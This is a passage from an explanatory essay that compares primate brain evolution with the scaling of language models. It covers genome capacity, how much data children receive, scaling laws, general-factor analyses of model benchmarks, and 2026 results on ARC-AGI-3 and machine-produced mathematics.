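Applying the chart to AI is harder still, because a language model has no equivalent of body mass. Sutskever may well be right that developers need to find something new to scale, but the evidence has to come from experiments on AI. A counterpart to the hominin line would have to make a model's error fall faster as its training data grows. When Joel Hestness and colleagues (2017) measured scaling in several kinds of neural network, better designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster.

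### Size, small changes and culture

Brain size alone is not the best explanation for the gap between apes and humans. Human brains reached their modern size long before most of the technology that makes the gap look so large. Their wiring also differs from that of ape brains, and growth may or may not have caused those differences. Still, nobody has grown a chimpanzee with a human-sized brain, so we can't rule out that size was enough.

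The evidence fits a larger brain plus small changes better than a larger brain alone. Duplicated genes seem to have enlarged the human cortex and altered its wiring. A few such changes could have had large effects on a brain that could already learn from experience.

Culture explains why people's abilities kept growing after their brains stopped getting bigger. But culture can't explain the difference between apes and humans without changes in the brain, because apes that grow up among people still learn much less than children do. The best explanation is therefore that brains grew, a few changes altered how they worked, and culture gave them far more to learn.

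Only the claim that size was enough supports scaling alone in the strict sense. The combined explanation supports the weaker claim that a system with most of the right machinery could improve enormously if developers made it larger and changed a few things. An ape's brain was such a system, but we can't tell from apes whether today's language models are.

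## How training a model differs from evolution and childhood

A newborn child knows very little, but its brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. The genome guides the brain's growth. Experience then adjusts the connections between neurons, and other people supply much of that experience through culture. The development of a language model has roughly corresponding parts. Engineers choose a training method and an architecture, which is the pattern in which the model's units connect. Training sets the strength of those connections, and people wrote most of the text used in training.

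Training a model corresponds only loosely to evolution or childhood because it combines the roles of both. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, describes animals as the result of an outer loop, in which evolution changes genomes over generations, and an inner loop, in which learning changes one animal's brain during its life. A network that starts from random numbers has to acquire through training both what an animal inherits and what it learns, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for supervised training as "supervised learning".

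Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, likens pretraining to the outer loop, calling it "our crappy evolution" in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). A newborn zebra can run within minutes, whereas a network with random parameters controlling its legs would only make them twitch. Pretraining gives a model a comparable head start. But evolution can't pass on what animals learn. As Pope points out, the members of a generation together take many billions of learning steps, and the results disappear when they die. Pretraining stores what the model learned in its parameters, which developers can copy.

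Pretraining resembles childhood in that both adjust connections in response to experience. But a child chooses where to look and what to touch, whereas a model's predictions during pretraining don't affect the text it receives. Children also keep learning for life, while a model's parameters usually stop changing before people use it.

Pretraining also resembles cultural inheritance, because the text records what earlier generations worked out. However, the text leaves out much that a child learns by watching and practising, such as the skills gained by helping someone build a kayak.

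### What fits into a genome

How much could evolution have built into a human brain? Zador compares the information in the genome with the amount needed to list every connection. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record:

genome = 3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

A brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or 10^14 in total. To record where one synapse leads, a list must pick out one neuron among 10^11, which takes about 37 bits:

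wiring = 10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The list would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome did nothing except wire the brain. *Lost in translation* cites a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, which would still make the list about 17,000 times too long. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could easily specify every connection.

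The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A simple rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would produce a grid. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may be useful because it forces evolution to produce general rules instead of recording details.

Zador concludes that evolution supplies crucial built-in structure. Spiders hunt from birth, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own species. Built-in structure often helps animals learn, too. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore, although they have to learn what is in each place. Zador therefore advises AI researchers to look for better ways to wire networks, and gives convolutional networks as a successful example. These networks apply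 the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, an idea that came partly from studies of the visual cortex.

Others conclude the opposite, that such a small genome supplies little more than a learning rule. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* supports this for vision. The researchers raised chicks in chambers that showed them a single object, then trained networks on simulated views from inside the chambers. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. This suggests that a general learning system can acquire the skill from a chick's experience, but it doesn't show that chicks start with only such a system.

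The calculation can't settle the disagreement, because the genome has room for both a learning rule and a great many inborn preferences and wiring rules. Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, which is far less than a list of synapses would take up but enough to hold the text of about a thousand books. A learning rule would need very little of that space. Only experiments can show how many inborn preferences and wiring rules the genome contains.

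In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador's group tested the idea on artificial networks. A small network, acting as the genome, took the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The larger network had to recognise handwritten digits. With a "genome" 322 times smaller than itself, it identified 94% correctly before any further training, compared with 10% by guessing and 98% after ordinary training.

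A narrow bottleneck can thus pass on a skill. But when the researchers used colour photographs, the networks that inherited a skill started ahead but learned no faster afterwards. Inheriting a skill with digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, though the early layers of a network for photographs helped another network learn house numbers. The experiment supports Zador's claim about inborn skills better than his hope that a bottleneck will produce better learners. It also used far less compression than a human genome would need.

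### Fitting without understanding

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) describe evolution, brains and artificial networks as versions of one process, which they call direct fit. Each adjusts a very large number of quantities until the result fits its surroundings, without working out the rules that govern those surroundings.

Suppose someone measures the height of a thrown ball many times in its first second of flight. A physicist who finds the equation can predict the ball's height a second later, which is extrapolation. A flexible network trained on the same measurements can predict the height at any moment between them, which is interpolation, but it may go badly wrong outside that first second. Hasson and colleagues argue that interpolation is much more powerful than scientists used to think, because if the examples are numerous and varied enough, almost everything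 a learner meets will lie between cases it has already met.

The researchers' main example is a face-recognition network that trained on 200 million images of 8 million people and could then recognise strangers almost perfectly. They predict that it would do worse with East Asian faces if it had trained only on Western ones. People know about 5,000 faces, and they expect that a network trained on that many would perform more like a person.

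This account gives a good reason to expect larger models to improve when they also train on more varied data. It gives less reason to expect general intelligence, which includes solving new problems. Many problems that look new are combinations of old ones and may lie within the range of the training data, but an approach that nobody has described may lie outside it. Hasson and colleagues accepted that the networks of 2020 fell short on some high-level tasks. Evolution has a similar weakness, because a species that fits its habitat closely can die out when the habitat changes.

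### Millions of words and trillions

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) recorded young American children at home and found that they heard about 12,000 words a day from adults. At that rate, a child hears about 44 million words by the age of ten. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), according to TeamDay's *Andrej Karpathy*. In 2025, Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish how many tokens they use. The table is based on the assumption that a token is about three-quarters of a word, as in English.

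| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child by age 3 | 13 million |
| Child by age 10 | 44 million |
| Llama 3 (2024) | about 11 trillion |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion |

Qwen3 was trained on about 600,000 times as many words as a child hears by age ten, assuming the child hears 12,000 words a day.

Words are only part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, estimates that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours would have received about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as Qwen3's training text. Much of what the eyes send is repetition, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so sight can't be essential for either.

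Counting only what a child hears leaves out the benefit it gets from its ancestors' experience, which can reach it biologically only through the genome. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. That is about 2,700 times as much as the genome, so pretraining has to fill in far more detail than evolution can pass on.

Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, cutting Qwen3's training text to a ten-year-old's 44 million words would make the part of its error that depends on data about 40 times larger. This extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, but a model trained on so little text would clearly be much worse at conversation than a ten-year-old. Better design can close some of the gap. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition run by Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2023) for models trained on at most 100 million words, the best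 entries did well on tests of grammar, mainly because of better architecture and training methods.

Children show that general intelligence doesn't require trillions of words. Developers may still reach it by using more text to make up for the lack of whatever lets a child learn from so little, but the human example isn't evidence that this will work. Today's pretraining also compares badly with childhood by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency.

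### Would a larger brain take 60 years to train?

Gros estimates that a brain twice the usual size would need 60 years of training instead of 15, because doubling the size quadruples the computation. He suggests this may be why human brains stopped growing during evolution. Performance in machine learning also often stays low for most of training and rises late, so he expects the larger brain to give its owner an advantage only after 40 or 50 years.

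The calculation confuses computation with time. A brain with twice as many neurons has twice as many working at once, so it should also do about twice as much computation each second:

training time = computation ÷ speed = 4 ÷ 2 = 2 times as long

That gives 30 years, not 60. Estimating from the amount of data needed gives the same answer. If a brain twice as large needs twice as much experience, and experience arrives at a fixed rate, the larger brain needs twice as long to get it.

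Even 30 years is too pessimistic. The rule that data should double with model size describes the best way to use a fixed amount of computation, and doesn't imply that a larger model does worse on the same data. In Hoffmann's formula, doubling only the parameters cuts the part of the error that depends on model size by about 21%. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models reach a given level of performance after fewer examples. If brains worked the same way, a child with a larger brain would be ahead of one with a smaller brain at 15.

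Real brains don't follow the rule either. Under it, a person with a brain 25% larger than average would need 23 years to mature instead of 15, and nobody has observed such a delay. Chimpanzees have about two-fifths as many cortical neurons as humans, so they should finish training at about two and a half, but they are still nursing at that age and usually don't breed until they are over ten. Gros bases his link between size and performance partly on programs that play board games, which may explain why it fits children poorly. He also accepts that other limits, such as energy, may have determined the size of our brains. The known disadvantages of large brains explain slow growth better than his scaling argument does.

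### What limits a brain and what limits a machine

Energy, birth and lifespan limit brains because each individual has to grow its own. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Every mother must feed her child's growing brain, give birth to the child, and keep it alive until it has learned enough to be useful. These limits don't apply directly to machines, because developers can spread a model over thousands of chips and copy it after training.

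However, machines use far more energy in training. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million hours of chip time, on chips that use up to 700 watts. That is up to 22 gigawatt-hours, about 8,000 times what a brain uses in its first 15 years. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text, would need 100 times the computation. On the same chips, it would use about a gigawatt for three months, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. More efficient chips would use less power, but developers would still need enough chips and the electricity to run them.

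Data may be harder to increase. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. That is only about eight times as much as Qwen3 used. By Hoffmann's formula, increasing both parameters and text eightfold would remove about half of the reducible error. Developers would then have to reuse text or find other data. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, adds that nobody has an internet-scale record of physical interaction with the world.

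Developers can also generate data artificially. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), two researchers who co-founded a company argue that this won't be enough. Javed says that people must still decide which artificial data is good, and Sutton adds that any simulation is tiny compared with the world. When a host points out that some newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replies that engineers had to keep correcting the simulations against real roads, which shows that simulation takes a lot of human work but not that it fails.

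Sutton and Javed want to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually and runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, because just storing the parameters in memory would probably use more power than that. They hope hardware will improve a hundredfold in five to ten years. Sutton assumes it doubles every 18 months, which would take about ten years.

### Squirrels, zebras and ghosts

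Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that make good use of more computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Many researchers took this as support for scaling language models, but Sutton called such models the wrong starting point in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, whereas language models learn what a person would say and have no goal in the world by which to judge whether it was right. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only "a small veneer" on top.

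The timing of evolution partly supports him. Mammal brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the human additions took only a few million. Zador finds no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains lack. But a step that evolution took quickly may still be hard for engineers, and they may not have to take it last. Patel pointed out that models can solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can, but lack the continual learning that all mammals have. Understanding a squirrel wouldn't explain why people build on what they learn from each other so much more than other animals do.

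Sutton and Patel disagreed most sharply about imitation. Sutton said that it plays no part in basic animal learning, because nobody shows an infant how to move its muscles. Patel cited Henrich's work on culture and replied that an Arctic hunter can't work out alone how to catch a seal and has to copy his elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. By 2026 he called language and learning from others extremely important, though he still argued that a pupil who hears "Paris" has to discover how to pronounce it.

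He is right about muscles, but an animal can learn from others which steps to take even if it has to find the movements itself, as the chimpanzees did when they learned to open a puzzle box from a trained companion. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is correct, such learning also helped large brains evolve.

Patel later defended imitation as a starting point for models, describing it on the Dwarkesh Podcast as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The comparison is incomplete, because a model's guess in pretraining doesn't affect what comes next, so the model can't learn the consequences of its actions. He argued more convincingly that imitation makes a model good enough to solve some problems, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reward. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which were not a mistake to use even though they will run out.

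Sutton's strongest point is that most models stop learning when people start using them. If developers keep training a model on new examples, it tends to lose what it knew. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, explain that training on a new task improves the model only at that task and does nothing to protect older skills. They propose networks that grow new structure, as embryos do. Sutton prefers to give each connection its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and to keep adding random units. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes the reply that a whole system could learn continually even if the language model inside it did not. A model that keeps notes learns continually to some extent, but notes may be a poor substitute for practice when learning a new skill.

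Karpathy agrees with Sutton that language models are unlike animals, and calls the models ghosts because they imitate what people have written. But he doubts that animals support Sutton's case. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) quotes him as saying that a single algorithm able to learn everything would be incredible, but that animals don't have one, because evolution has already given them many of their abilities. A zebra, for example, doesn't learn to walk by reinforcement. Karpathy would like to make models more like animals, but thinks it would be hard.

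This is a good objection to starting from nothing, but Sutton doesn't insist on that. In 2026 he said he takes animals as an inspiration, not a requirement, and that prior knowledge and learning should work together. He expects people to copy robots that have already learned instead of training each one from scratch. The remaining disagreement is about what the first such system should start from. Text is the most convenient source, but it contains little of what a zebra inherits about balance and movement.

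## What scaling has produced in machines so far

Developers have made language models far larger since 2020, and the results are more direct evidence about scaling than the fossil record. If size produces general intelligence, larger models should improve at many unrelated tasks together, including tasks unlike those in their training.

### A general factor across models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, looked for this pattern with the methods psychologists use to find g. They treated 29 language models as the individuals and 27 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the cognitive tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56. But three factors (comprehension, reasoning and text prediction) described the results better than one. Larger models scored higher on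 all three. Size was not the only thing that mattered, since models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse. The sample was small, and even the three factors fitted the data poorly.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found one strong general factor. It explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Some of the factor's strength comes from the choice of tests. All 12 were verbal, and three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were nearly one test counted three times.

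Other samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a main component to which every test contributed, and smaller ones for reasoning and programming. Its 77 models had only been pretrained, so the general factor doesn't depend on fine-tuning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors to differences in which models were sampled and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

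Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on the general factor to rank models. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch reports that GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 167 in September 2026. The index is useful for comparing models released years apart, but it assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale, so a rising score can't show that ability is general.

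Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to test whether a single general capability explains AI models' benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variance in scores. A second, much weaker component separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, from the rest.

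### What else could produce the factor

Size alone can make unrelated skills rise together. Suppose scores on a history test and a programming test each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of model size, and nothing else connects them. The two tests will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about the level found in human intelligence tests. Biologists have the same difficulty with G, because species with large brains may do better on two tests for different reasons.

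Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for scale. Across 4,395 models and 19 tasks, removing the effect of parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so three-quarters of it remained. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that included size, the single dominant factor split into several. But a version without size split in nearly the same way once Kearns had transformed the raw scores to allow for guessing and ceiling effects, so the transformation seems to have contributed more to the split than the correction for size did.

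Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Two models with seven billion parameters can differ tenfold in how much text they trained on, so some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in data and compute. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between parameters and general ability, and most of the gain occurred below ten billion parameters.

Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that any two tests will agree strongly in a sample of models from 2019 to 2025, because the later models are better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the average improvement over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so models that are good for their date are still good at most things.

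Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among the four models released after September 2024. With four models and four tests, the first component of random scores would explain between half and two-thirds of the variance on average, so the 64% could mean that the general factor has gone or that these models were too similar on old tests to reveal it. Krakauer also reports that most pairs of tests correlate negatively once the general component is removed, at −0.24 on average, and interprets this as a sign of hidden trade-offs. But that component is almost a plain average of five scores, so the remainders left after removing it must nearly cancel out, and they would correlate at about −0.25 even without any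 trade-offs.

Shared training text is harder to rule out. Most models are trained on overlapping sets of web pages, and many are modified copies of the same few base models. This resembles shared ancestry in primates, which biologists correct for using a family tree. None of these analyses makes a similar correction, though Ilić and Gignac did discard more than 3,000 models that looked too similar to others.

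Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that training on anything useful improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

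If the abilities are separate, developers may still reach great breadth by scaling, but they will have to develop each ability individually, and the general factor will be a poor predictor of how a model handles a task that nobody prepared it for.

### How much of the progress came from size

For several years OpenAI trained each main GPT model with far more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual increase at about a hundredfold. But GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was still clearly better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-4.5 and 86% for GPT-5.

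Larger pretraining runs still improved models, but developers had found cheaper ways to do so. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, matched or beat the scores this trend predicts.

One of these is more efficient pretraining. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a study from Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months. After t months, the same compute is therefore worth

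efficiency gain = 2^(t/8)

Ordinary efficiency gains come to a factor of eight over two years but only 1.7 over the six months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so they can't explain much of the difference. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms over the whole period they studied.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the two causes are hard to separate. Most of the improvements tested saved little compute. The largest gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so at small scales it would have looked like a minor improvement. This gives some support to Ngo's suspicion that larger systems make new ideas more valuable. The transformer's error also fell faster with compute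 than the older network's, which is the closest thing in AI to Sutskever's steeper line for hominins.

Epoch attributes GPT-5 mainly to more training after pretraining, which can include reinforcement learning on problems that the model reasons through in writing. Gros explains that the model in effect adds its own thoughts to the user's question and then answers the combination. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning alone by applying it to a finished base model. The model's score on a mathematics competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 71% with no extra parameters.

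It is less clear whether such training creates new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems. The training may mostly have made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Reliability still matters a great deal. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish a ten-step task in about 3% of attempts, compared with about 60% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time.

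Scaling in the strict sense produced the base models, which were broad but unreliable, and the systems people use now required more than scaling.

### Games without instructions

Knowledge benchmarks can't distinguish a general learner from a model that has read almost everything. François Chollet designed the ARC tests to make reading less useful. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and how they change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet reported in December 2024 that scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%. It had trained partly on the test's public practice puzzles, as the rules allowed, but such a sharp rise after years of little progress from larger models is strong evidence that more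 pretraining was not what the earlier models needed.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. People can solve all the games. The scores below depend partly on how many actions a player needs. They come from the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* and its reports on the two later models.

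| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, software with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. They differ in the program around the model, which determines what information remains available to the model as a game goes on. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

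Giving a model better software for its memory is fair, since people also take notes, but it changes what the score measures. If Astra needs well-designed notes to do its best, the tested system includes some of OpenAI's engineering, and someone might have to redo that engineering for a different kind of problem. The near-perfect score shows what the model and software can do together on these games, but the lower score is a better guide to how the model would perform on a task its developer had not expected.

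Even the lower score makes it hard to argue that systems built on language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems. Six months earlier, the best of them could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. However, the benchmark tests only one kind of novelty. The foundation scores models on unpublished games, but developers can practise on the published ones and build similar games for reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to judge how unfamiliar the format was. Chollet himself defines intelligence by how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill, which a score alone doesn't measure.

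Results on open-ended work are weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. This was a small study of a model older than Astra, but it suggests that knowing which result is worth having is a different skill from finishing a game, where a clear signal shows that the player has won.

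### Do models add to knowledge?

Human culture grows because people add to what they inherit. A model could have very broad knowledge and add nothing. Success on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, doesn't show whether models can add knowledge, because mathematicians already had the answers. Models have still made real progress on it. The best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, which is not identical to the earlier set, and later solved the only problem that no AI had solved before.

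Open problems are a better test, although it can be hard to tell whether a problem is open. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that it had found solutions in published papers that he hadn't known about. The search was useful, but the solutions came from existing human knowledge.

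A clearer case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument for Erdős problem 728. A second AI system, Aristotle, turned the argument into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that people had proved similar results by similar methods. The result was therefore new, though close to what was already known.

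On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

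A Lean proof makes reasoning errors very unlikely, but people must still check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and decide whether the result is new and important. Mathematicians have had about a day to do this. If even a tenth of the manuscripts turn out to be correct and original, models will have done much more in mathematics than repeat their training data.

Credit is harder to assign in laboratory science, where a discovery depends on years of measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen group told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

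None of this is yet cumulative culture among machines, which would require later models to repeatedly learn from the discoveries of earlier ones and build on them. Developers could arrange this, for example by adding machine-written proofs to the next model's training data. Mathematics is the easiest field to try it in, because a computer can reject a false proof before other models learn from it. In most other fields, people still have to find out which new ideas are wrong.

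### Whether more of the same will be enough

Yann LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs an internal model of how its actions change the world, and that predicting text is a poor way to learn one. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence against his view, because a player has to learn what its actions do, but its worlds are small grids where each move has a clear result. His argument is stronger for the physical world, where a robot has to deal with friction, soft objects and parts it can't see.

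The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI. He has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that some of the most successful recent systems write and run computer code. He has a point, since running code is different from making a network larger. But the networks learned to write code from examples, while critics in this tradition usually expected that people would have to build much of the symbolic machinery by hand.

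Sutskever's objection is that models generalise much worse than people, as he told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practised for 100 hours. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research. He thought that making models another hundred times larger would help but would not transform what they can do. He later clarified that current methods will keep improving models, but that something important will still be missing.

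The 2026 results don't refute his claim. Astra's scores show that models can now do things he may not have expected so soon, but not how much practice the model needed. To test his claim, researchers would have to give a model and a person the same small amount of experience with an unfamiliar skill and compare what each could do afterwards.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is a prominent defender of continued scaling. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he repeated his view, held since 2017, that clever techniques matter less than compute, plentiful and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. He counts reinforcement learning as one such objective. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) projects that, if current trends hold, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

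This is scaling in the loose sense, and the evidence for it is good. Progress has continued through several changes of method, and people who predicted it would stop at a particular benchmark have often been wrong. But Amodei and Sutskever disagree less than it seems, since both expect developers to use more compute and to use it differently. They differ over whether the next change will be another objective of a familiar kind or an idea nobody has had yet, which can't be determined from a trend line. Hardly any leading developer now relies on scaling alone in the strict sense.

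### Predictions from the primate accounts

Biologists and psychologists developed their accounts of primate intelligence to explain animals, so researchers must extend each one to predict anything about models. A failed prediction about models is only weak evidence against an account of primates, because a model can acquire an ability in a way no animal could. Observations of models are more useful as evidence about which parts of an account apply to machines.

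| Account | What it predicts for larger models | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: humans can store and handle more information than apes | Larger models improve at most tasks together and can deal with more items at once | Scores do rise together, and size explains part of this. Better memory software raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, but reinforcement learning also brought large gains with no increase in size |
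| New machinery: humans gained a mechanism that apes lack | Enlarging a model leaves some failures in place until developers add what is missing | Four years of larger models barely raised scores on the first ARC test, and reasoning training then raised them sharply. The change was in training, with no new built-in mechanism for rules or relations |
| Social: rivals and allies made intelligence pay | Models that only read stay weak at general problem-solving, and need to compete or cooperate with others | Models became broad without living in groups, though their text is full of social life |
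| Ecological: finding and extracting food made intelligence pay | Models improve most when they act on varied problems and experience the results | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers brought large gains, mostly in mathematics and programming. Transfer to unrelated tasks is uncertain |
| Cultural: learning from others made larger brains pay | Models gain breadth from inherited knowledge, then slow down unless they can add to it | Human text gave models most of their breadth. They have begun to add results in mathematics, but have not yet shown that they build on each other's discoveries over many generations |
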